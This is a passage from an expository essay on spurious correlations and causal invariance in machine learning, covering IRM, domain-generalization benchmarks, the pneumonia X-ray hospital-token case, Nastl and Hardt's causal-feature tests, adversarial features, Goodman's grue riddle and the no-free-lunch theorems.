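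Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits, a kind of task that Marty and colleagues later used. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The network trained with IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 73.0% scored by a network that saw the test digits in grey.

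### Too few environments

The coloured digits had one proxy and two training environments, but real photographs have many proxies. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) models proxies as environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments, alongside features whose relation to the label is fixed. In the linear case, IRM succeeds if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some rule that relies on environmental features also satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower error than the intended rule.

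A spurious predictor can look invariant when there are too few environments. Suppose a program measures grass and sunshine in each photograph, with the same amount of independent noise in each measurement. In one country, cow photographs average 2 for grass and 1 for sunshine. In another, they average 1 and 2. Camel photographs average the negatives of these scores in each country. The best weight for either proxy alone differs between the countries, but the sum of the two averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, so it looks invariant. In a third country where cows average 1 and 1, the sum would average 2, so it would no longer look invariant. With two proxies, three environments are enough, though designers might need a thousand and one if there are a thousand proxies.

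Rosenfeld and colleagues do not call such features spurious, because in their model the label causes them. Y also causes X₂ in the linear example, so the two have a real causal connection, but a predictor cannot rely on it when someone changes X₂.

Their result for non-linear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments, and all the features for inputs further away. Almost no training examples fall in the outer region, so the penalty there is tiny. In a new environment that differs enough from the old ones, the predictor behaves like one trained without IRM, and if the proxies' correlation with the label has reversed, its accuracy can be close to zero. Training environments that covered all the possibilities would prevent this, but ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well. The proof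 shows that IRM's objective permits such a predictor, but not that training usually produces one.

In practice the gains were small even without such a construction. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped to invent IRM, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven image collections. They held out one environment at a time for testing and tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, such as λ. The table shows average test accuracy for ordinary training and for IRM.

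| Data used to choose settings | All collections, ordinary | All collections, IRM | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment, which an engineer would not have. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three procedures for choosing settings. On five of the same datasets, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later reported average accuracies of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM.

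The comparison is not entirely fair to IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every collection except the coloured digits, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to labels. A network trained on photographs may fail on cartoons because it has never seen one, and removing a proxy would not help. Still, the collections included Beery and colleagues' photographs of wild animals at different locations, where backgrounds should matter. IRM scored 47.9% on these, within the margin of error of the 47.2% for ordinary training.

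### Invariance methods in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still recommend IRM in its original form. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as the remedy for models that fail when they are moved between hospitals. In its example, one hospital takes high-resolution images mostly of high-risk patients, so fine image texture correlates with disease there but not at a second hospital. Training only on the first hospital's data does not penalize a model for using texture. The example suits IRM because someone has already identified two environments where the correlation between texture and disease differs.

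*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes invariant risk minimization (IRM) as needing data from enough environments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers invariance methods useful only when the environments expose the right variation. It also warns that large pretrained models may appear robust because their training covered so many cases, but may still fail when the causal relations change.

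Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why penalties with the same purpose behave so differently. They borrow the mathematics of magnets, in which magnetisation disappears above a critical temperature. In their simplest model, one type of penalty removes a feature completely once its strength passes

λ꜀ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ

where a measures how well the feature predicts the target, μ is the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights, and γ measures how much the feature's relation to the target varies between environments. With μ = 0.1, a shortcut with a = 0.8 and γ = 1 disappears at 6.3. A more stable feature with a = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 lasts until 35, so any strength between the two removes only the shortcut, even though the shortcut is the better predictor in training. Penalties of another type shrink the shortcut but never remove it at any finite strength.

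Experiments with small networks supported these predictions. However, the calculation assumes that γ is known. Wang and colleagues also stress that a finite number of training environments does not by itself determine which features, or combinations of features, are sensitive to the environment. Designers have to add assumptions about the causal structure, so better penalties do not solve the problem of the grass and the sunshine.

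These methods usually also require someone to label the environments, as *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. That paper studies a further difficulty, which is that the target labels may change in meaning from one setting to another. *GRIT* (2025) instead uses pairs of examples that share the stable features and the label but differ in the rest. The differences within pairs help to estimate what a predictor should ignore. This method is close to swapping "ambiance" for "atmosphere" in a review, and it likewise depends on someone knowing which changes do not affect the correct answer.

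Researchers have been slow to apply invariant learning to language models. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies it to text classifiers used on data from a new mix of sources, and *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) uses IRM's condition when correcting models that handle images and text. But according to Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, the main methods were designed for classifying images or tables, and nobody had adapted them to models that generate text and are trained with LoRA, a way of retraining a large model with less computation.

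### Is invariance constant conjunction across environments?

A follower of Hume can claim that these methods extend Hume's own. Peters and colleagues deliberately leave the word "causality" out of their central assumption, which is only about which distributions stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas holds across experiments, although it is hard to say which quantity causes which. Hume never thought that a pattern was constant if it held on one farm but failed at the coast. Sorting the data by country just keeps the many ordinary cases from hiding the exceptions.

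A follower of Hume has to allow a looser kind of constancy, because in the linear example X₁ does not determine Y, but the best prediction of Y from X₁ stays the same. Hume's example of the ships is a precedent, since the share that return could be the same for every port.

The barometer shows a limit of this claim. Suppose fifty harbours have reliable barometers, storms are more common in some harbours than in others, and nobody has recorded the air pressure. The needle predicts storms equally well everywhere, so IRM gives no grounds for discarding it. Invariant causal prediction would report the needle as a cause, because the empty set of predictors fails its invariance test and the needle passes. The missing pressure readings violate the assumption about unrecorded variables, but nothing in the data reveals this. Because nobody intervenes on the needle in any harbour, the fifty environments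 only provide more instances of the same constant conjunction.

Data from one harbour with a stuck needle would correct the mistake, and a follower of Hume can use that data as well as anyone. The disagreement is about harbours where the needle could stick but never has. Arjovsky and colleagues want low error in every possible environment, "both observable and hypothetical", and their examples include switching off the sun. Mill relied on the same idea when he argued that night would continue if the sun stopped rising. A survey of actual environments can support such a claim only with an assumption about which relations would stay the same, and the causal structure supplies that assumption. Invariance departs from Hume on this point. Designers cannot easily avoid making the same kind of assumption, because they train models for places where nobody has yet collected data.

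Researchers may still disagree about the causal structure. Schölkopf has argued that the relation between input and label tends to be stable when the input causes the label, and to vary when the label causes the input. He thinks the label causes the input in handwritten digits, because the digit the writer has in mind produces the strokes. In a dialogue at the end of a paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, a fictional student objects that people usually label pictures by looking at them, so the picture causes the label. The student's companion replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the same patient. The image and the label are then both effects of the tumour, like the barometer needle and the storm, but a doctor would be foolish to ignore the image just because it doesn't cause the label.

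## The case for usefulness: when a non-causal regularity is worth using

Whether a correlation is worth trusting depends on what someone wants it for. The correlation between a barometer's reading and the weather is useful to a sailor deciding whether to leave harbour, but not to someone hoping to prevent a storm.

Bell and Wang take this view of machine learning. They argue that whether a correlation is spurious rarely depends on the data, and more often depends on what a developer or user intends the model to do. Their evidence comes from how researchers use the word "spurious".

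### Four standards for a bad correlation

Bell and Wang searched a database of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They found 713 papers that were free online and had at least one citation. From a random sample of 200, they kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 frequently cited works. Both read all 65, noted why each treated a correlation as bad, and agreed on a list of reasons. They then went through the other 513 papers with an assistant and kept 222 more, none of which required an addition to the list.

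| Standard | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold in data it has not seen | 126 |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 |

Many papers appealed to more than one standard, and Bell and Wang find each standard incomplete. Relevance, for example, depends on how someone defines the task. A photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, shows an angler holding a fish and is labelled "tench". The collection has labels for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer might well have considered the angler relevant too.

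Researchers who appeal to generalizability rarely specify which new data they have in mind. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so without a limit on which data count, every correlation would be spurious. Appealing to human-likeness means assuming that people all see in much the same way, but psychologists have found substantial differences between societies. Developers also often want a system that does better than people.

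Generalization and fairness can conflict. People direct so much abuse at minority groups online that mentions of those groups have a stable correlation with toxicity. A model that relies on this correlation may generalize well, but it will also penalize harmless comments that mention the same groups.

### The metal token

Bell and Wang's main illustration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

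Each network's score is the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861 on the two collections together. A network trained on both scored 0.931 on new images from the same mixture, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of its success on the mixture probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

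To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Score on both hospitals | Score at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
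| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia in the training set, the better the network did on new images from the same hospitals. At Indiana, however, all four training sets with unequal pneumonia rates across hospitals produced lower scores than the set with equal rates. Every patient there comes from the same hospital system, so anything the network treats as a sign of Mount Sinai only makes its ranking of patients less accurate.

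One such sign is a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Zech and colleagues saw the token's influence in a network they had trained to identify the hospital, which was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They concluded that a separate network, trained to detect pneumonia, could exploit the same clue. Bell and Wang write as if the pneumonia network had been shown to do so.

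The token fails the relevance standard if the task is to examine someone's lungs. If the task is to decide which images in a pile from different hospitals a radiologist should read first, the hospital is relevant, because one hospital has far more pneumonia. Under the generalizability standard, the token is acceptable for new patients at the two original hospitals but spurious at Indiana. It could harm an NIH patient who has pneumonia but receives a low score because few other NIH patients have the disease.

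The token also fails the standard of human-likeness, because a radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from it. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) apply that standard to X-rays of COVID-19 patients, calling a feature confounding if "a person would clearly rule out" using it. But people cannot rule out features they cannot see. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, in a typical NIH image, about 36 were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Erasing the token would therefore probably do little to stop the network from identifying the hospital.

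By Hume's test, the token is not part of the cause of pneumonia, whatever the task, because people get pneumonia in places where no technician has put a token on them. The pale patches that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray are the radiologist's best evidence, but by the same test they are not part of the cause either, because people also get pneumonia without anyone taking an X-ray.

Even a pattern that holds everywhere can be unsuitable for a particular purpose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so tubes appear in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. The network might then do well on every hospital's records but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

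### Predicting from effects

The patches on the X-ray are effects of pneumonia, and the pixels that show a cow are effects of the cow. If designers let a model use only causes of its target, they would discard the intended feature in both cases. Calling a feature a shortcut whenever it neither causes the target nor is part of it would also be too strict, since the patches fit that description.

Hume accepted reasoning from effects to causes. In the *Enquiry*, he says that a man who finds a watch on a desert island will conclude that people have been there, though the watch did not cause them to be there. The second half of his rule 4, that the same effect always comes from the same cause, allows this inference.

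He still needs a way to separate the patches from the token. One could reverse his test and ask whether the feature ever occurs without the disease. Tokens appear on images of healthy people, so pneumonia does not produce them. But fluid in the lungs can also produce pale patches, so a strict version of the reversed test would reject the patches too. An intervention works better, because curing the pneumonia clears the patches it produced but leaves the token where it was.

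Even a genuine effect can be an unstable guide. Suppose patches appear in 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, at every hospital. If p is the share of X-rays with pneumonia, Bayes's rule gives

P(pneumonia | patches) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, a patient with patches has an 82% chance of having the disease. At the NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, the chance is 10%. Pneumonia produces patches in the same way in both places, but the right prediction differs, and a doctor who ignored the hospital would get at least one of them badly wrong. The hospital can therefore be worth using in a prediction even though it does not cause the disease, provided the doctor knows its pneumonia rate.

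### Sixteen tests of causal features

A defender of causal methods can accept that effects help a model predict on familiar data and still expect causes to predict better in new domains. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested that expectation on 16 prediction tasks, using tables of data about people's health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each table came divided into domains, so Nastl and Hardt could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

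They sorted the features by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and a medical practitioner's advice. One example is their sorting for the task of predicting who has diabetes, where the domains are racial groups.

| Group | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex |
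| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the target or both affect it and are affected by it | Obesity, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on each group of features and on all the features together. They selected models by their accuracy in the training domains. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

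In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with every feature also had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy from the familiar domain to the new one. The causal models had a smaller drop only in predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

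The five tasks with anti-causal features are especially hard to explain for those who favor using only causal features. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than always giving the same answer in the familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Automated methods for finding causes did not help. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimization and four related methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

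Some of this was to be expected. For predicting deaths in hospital, the causal group had five features and the full table had 7,491, and a model with only five facts about a patient will predict poorly in any domain. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. The arguably causal group is a fairer comparison, with a less dramatic result. In 15 of the 16 tasks, its drop in accuracy between domains was indistinguishable from the drop with all features. This still doesn't support the claim that accuracy holds up better across domains when a model uses causal features.

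Nastl and Hardt also removed features one at a time and tried 500 random selections of features for each task. The only clear exception was the task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain rose when they removed the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

Later work has largely confirmed the ranking but disputed the explanation. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ranking to unrecorded causes that vary from place to place. Suppose a drug speeds recovery in every hospital, but hospitals with sicker patients prescribe more of it. A model trained on the pooled records may learn that the drug slows recovery. In a simulation with this structure, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization both got the direction of the effect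 wrong. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as averages, corrected the direction, and adding a feature that reflected the unrecorded cause reduced the error further.

On this account, a non-causal feature can be useful because it stands in for a cause missing from the dataset. This is consistent with causal theory, whose guarantee assumes that the dataset contains all the direct causes.

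*When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues on the same work, compares the three groups of features under five training methods. All five methods did better in new domains with all the features than with the causal ones alone. Boosted decision trees, the strongest method, reached 69.9% accuracy with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. But three of the other methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so leaving out the features least likely to be causes may sometimes help.

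### The worst case and the ordinary case

A more basic reply from the causal side is that its theory concerns worst-case error, not accuracy in typical new settings. If a model uses all the direct causes of the target and nothing interferes with the target itself, no other model has a smaller worst-case error, however much someone changes the features.

Using only causal features can make predictions less accurate. In the earlier example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The rule with the lowest error is ½X₁ + ½X₂, which has a mean squared error of ½. The causal rule uses X₁ alone and has a mean squared error of 1.

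| New conditions | Error of the causal rule | Error using both |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise in X₂ has variance 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise in X₂ has variance 99 | 1 | 25 |
| X₂ follows −Y instead of Y | 1 | 3.5 |

The noise in X₂ has to triple before the causal rule does as well as the rule that uses both features. Beyond that point, the error of the two-feature rule can grow without limit. Someone who expects mild changes should use both features, while someone who fears that the correlation will reverse should use the cause alone.

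Nastl and Hardt accept this theory. In their simulations, causal features were the best choice only under a strong shift, and they doubt that such shifts are common in the kind of data they studied. They argue that it is up to advocates of causal methods to produce real data sets where those methods succeed.

Artificial examples such as the coloured digits are easy to find. In a similar simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, the accuracy of a model trained in the ordinary way fell to 14% when the link between colour and label reversed, while a model restricted to shape stayed near 85%. The simulation's designers chose the reversal, so the result doesn't show how often one happens in practice.

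Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the standard tests rarely contain a reversal. In these tests, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on the new data, and many researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such a correlation, and showed that the relationship between the two accuracies disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed the relationship, which suggests that those sets cannot test what researchers use them to test. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing them to.

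Salaudeen (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. A data set can serve as a test of causal methods only if the non-causal correlation reverses in the new domain or becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

Averages can also hide a reversal. Suppose a test has 600 cows on grass and 400 on beaches. An older model recognizes 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 720 cows in total. A newer one relies more on grass and recognizes 95% and 45%, or 750 cows. The newer model scores higher overall but does worse on beaches. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used tests for such groups and found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test, in which models with higher accuracy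 on familiar data did worse.

A search for examples on which better models fail will always find a few, including mislabelled ones. That is unlikely to explain all of the subsets, given their size and the recognizable similarities among their members. Nobody seems to have searched Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks in the same way, so their averages may or may not mask similar subsets.

Other work suggests that the two sides have often been studying different kinds of shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts tests such as Waterbirds and the coloured digits, where a simple cue changes strongly, with the image collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, where the changes are subtle and involve many features. Methods designed to remove shortcuts suit the first kind of shift, but even there the gains can be small. On a version of the coloured digits with 2,000 training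 examples, invariant risk minimization reached 91.0% in the new environment and ordinary training reached 90.0%.

Harmful shifts occur outside artificial data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks trained to detect the disease on one collection of X-rays lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that handle images and text on questions where a spurious correlation suggests the wrong answer. The best model at the time scored 37.9%.

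Nastl and Hardt have good evidence that designers working with similar tabular data should start with all the features. Their results do not show what would happen if a correlation reversed. A hospital that changes its scanners next year cannot rely on an average over their 16 tasks, because as far as anyone knows, no comparable change occurred in any of them.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

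*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) challenges the view that a model should use only features people can recognize. The hospital signals spread across the X-rays seem to support that view, because doctors could not see them and they failed at Indiana. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a network mislabels it, but so slightly that people see no difference.

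In one experiment, researchers altered small photographs from ten classes so that a trained network gave each one a different, randomly chosen label. The network might now label a photograph of a dog "cat", while people still saw a dog. The researchers then replaced the true labels with the network's wrong ones and trained a new network on the altered photographs. Most of the labels in this training set would look wrong to a person.

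The new network still labeled 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a second version, every dog received the same wrong label, and likewise for each of the other classes. A network that learned from the visible animals would then get every unaltered photograph wrong, but the network trained on these labels was right 44% of the time. It must have learned from the faint alterations, which must contain something that also appears in unaltered photographs and predicts the correct class there.

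These features meet the standard of generalizability, at least for photographs from the same source, but not the standard of human-likeness. Whether to call them spurious therefore depends on which standard matters more. A developer building a tool to sort holiday photographs may welcome the extra accuracy they provide, but someone defending a system against deliberate tampering will want to remove them, because an attacker can change them without anyone noticing.

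The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed the result in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). He accepted that the features may be useful for prediction, but asked whether they are real properties of the things in the pictures or artefacts of the way networks process images. Predictive success does not settle this, because artefacts can also carry information. For example, the camera produces lens flare, but the flare still shows roughly where the sun was. A photographer who understands lenses knows when to trust the flare, and Buckner argues that we lack a comparable understanding of what networks detect.

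Hume's test helps little here, because nobody can name the circumstance to look for. Engineers can change the faint patterns and see the network's output change, which shows that the network depends on them. But they still could not say what a cow without those patterns would be, or whether one exists.

### Which patterns will last

Someone who predicts the tides from the brightness of the night can know what the pattern is for without knowing when it will hold. They must know that the moon causes both the tides and the light before they can infer that the method should still work next month but will fail under thick cloud or beside a floodlit harbour.

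Designers can choose the task, decide which harms to avoid and list the hospitals where a model has to work, but their choices don't determine whether a correlation holds in those hospitals. This is a serious objection to treating usefulness as a complete account. Generalizability was the most common of Bell and Wang's four standards, and it is the one that depends most on facts beyond the designers' control.

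A defender of usefulness can reply that causal knowledge doesn't guarantee success in a new setting either. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California, and social scientists are used to such variation. A cause often works only in combination with other conditions, which may be missing elsewhere. On this view, designers should collect some data where they intend to use the model instead of looking for a general mark of trustworthy patterns.

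In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a small amount of labelled data from a new setting can help. One of their examples is a model that predicts skin cancer and will be used on a population with different skin tones. Its designers know that one symptom will look different there, but not whether a second one will. They can train one model on the causes alone and another that adds the second symptom, then use a few labelled cases from the new population to choose between them.

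For linear models, they prove that this works if the best candidate's error is lower than its rivals' by at least roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled cases)

If the gap is much smaller, no method can reliably benefit from having the better candidate on the list. Large changes in the causal structure tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the new place is very different. Causal knowledge also shortens the list, because designers who know which symptoms could have changed don't have to consider every combination of features.

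Even a modest check can be hard to carry out. Zech and colleagues had 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 showed pneumonia. The network they had trained on X-rays from the other two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 on the Indiana set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it might rank them correctly anywhere from about three times in four to nearly nine times in ten.

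## When training contains no counterexample

Zech and colleagues could check their network on 39 cases of pneumonia from a hospital system it had never seen. Designers sometimes have nothing of the kind. Suppose someone replaces the 50 counterexamples in the cow and camel table with ordinary photographs:

| | On grass | On sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Camels | 0 | 500 | 500 |

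The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" now labels all 1,000 images correctly, and so does a rule based on the animal's shape. The two rules give the same output for each of these photographs, so their average errors are equal under any measure of error. Hume's test cannot rule out grass as the relevant feature unless the images include a cow on sand.

Two further rules also fit. If only the animal and the landscape matter, there are four kinds of photograph, and the collection has two of them. The missing two leave room for four rules:

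| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | "Cow" | "Camel" |
| Go by the landscape | "Camel" | "Cow" |
| "Cow" only if both suggest it | "Camel" | "Camel" |
| "Cow" if either suggests it | "Cow" | "Cow" |

Ten million more photographs of the same two kinds would not eliminate any of these rules. Bayes's rule shows why:

new odds = old odds × P(labels | animal rule) / P(labels | landscape rule)

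The two rules give each label in the collection the same probability, so the fraction is 1. Someone who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the animal rule will still be at 3 to 1 after the last photograph. If 5% of labels are wrong, one photograph of a cow on sand labelled "cow" would multiply the odds by 19, to 57 to 1, because that label has a 95% chance under the animal rule and a 5% chance under the landscape rule.

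### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a general version of this problem in 1954, and *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019) applies it to machine learning. Choose a future time t. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so each is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

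According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume argued that if reason led us from past cases to new ones, it would need the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that no argument can establish this principle without circularity. Goodman's riddle remains even if we grant the principle, because new cases can resemble old ones in different ways. An emerald found after t could resemble the earlier ones by being green or by being grue. Similarly, a cow on a beach resembles the cows in the collection in its anatomy and the camels in its surroundings.

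Goodman answered the obvious objection, that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not, by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. He defined "bleen" to apply to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and would think "green" the contrived word.

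Goodman's answer was that some predicates are entrenched, meaning that people have often used them to predict new cases. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he held that we should drop the one whose predicates are less entrenched. People have long made predictions with "green" but not with "grue". The choice then depends on human practice rather than on anything in the emeralds, which is similar to Hume's appeal to habit.

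Entrenchment eliminates odd rules, such as one that labels a cow "cow" until 2030 and "camel" afterwards. It does much less against a rule based on grass, because "grass" is as familiar a word as "horns". Another of Goodman's ideas helps more. Someone who has opened many bags of marbles and found a single colour in each can infer the colour of a new bag from one marble. Similarly, someone who knows that animals of one species usually share a shape, but can stand in many places, has a reason to identify a cow by its shape. That knowledge comes from experience of other animals, not from the thousand photographs.

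Deng and Varzi say the usual answer in machine learning is Occam's razor, which advises choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits. This favors the hypothesis that emeralds are green, at least for people who speak our language. But they also mention a program that seemed to identify criminals from portraits, until critics found that it was sorting people by whether they frowned. The research on simplicity bias has already shown that a simple rule can be a poor one.

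### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the no-free-lunch theorems, from which some computer scientists have concluded that no method of learning is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with someone who tries to predict on three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and nasty bowls. Any method makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two in another three and three in the last. If all eight are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, like a coin toss.

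The same count applies to the cows. Suppose the four rules in the second table are equally likely to be true. Whichever rule a learner chooses will label both missing kinds of photograph correctly in one of the four cases, only one kind in two cases, and neither in the last.

Wolpert took his results to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging, because treating every possible continuation as equally likely amounts to assuming that what we have seen is no evidence about what we have not seen. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so no method can beat guessing. Wolpert challenged his critics to justify a different assumption, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he had not justified this one.

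Any procedure that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. A program that turns a thousand photographs into a single rule must therefore have some preference that did not come from the photographs. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias.

Many standard methods, however, take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, which statisticians call a model. We can then judge a method relative to the candidates it is given. If engineers supply only rules about the animal's shape, they can sensibly look for a good one by choosing the rule with the lowest error on the photographs. If they supply all four rules from the table, the method is still justified, because a rule that does well on many photographs will probably do well on new ones from the same source. But all four rules do well on the photographs, and this justification does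 not extend to photographs from a different source, such as those taken at the beach.

The engineers must also justify their choice of candidates, and that justification will depend on earlier inductions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this may lead to an endless regress, but they still think this approach is closer to actual inquiry than a search for one principle about the uniformity of nature. An engineer can defend "go by the anatomy" with facts about cattle, which is easier than defending induction in general.

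### Identical training, different networks

When several rules fit the training data, the rule a learner adopts depends on its built-in biases, on what it learned earlier or on new data. It can also depend on chance, because engineers usually start a network from random weights and train it on the examples in random order.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In its early stages, infections grow at the rate

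β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days that the person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two terms. In the standard model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is about 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which depends on their product.

| β per day | D in days | Early growth rate | Infected at the peak |
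|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 6% |

Both settings match the first weeks of cases, but one predicts five times as many people ill at once. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the program's starting value for D.

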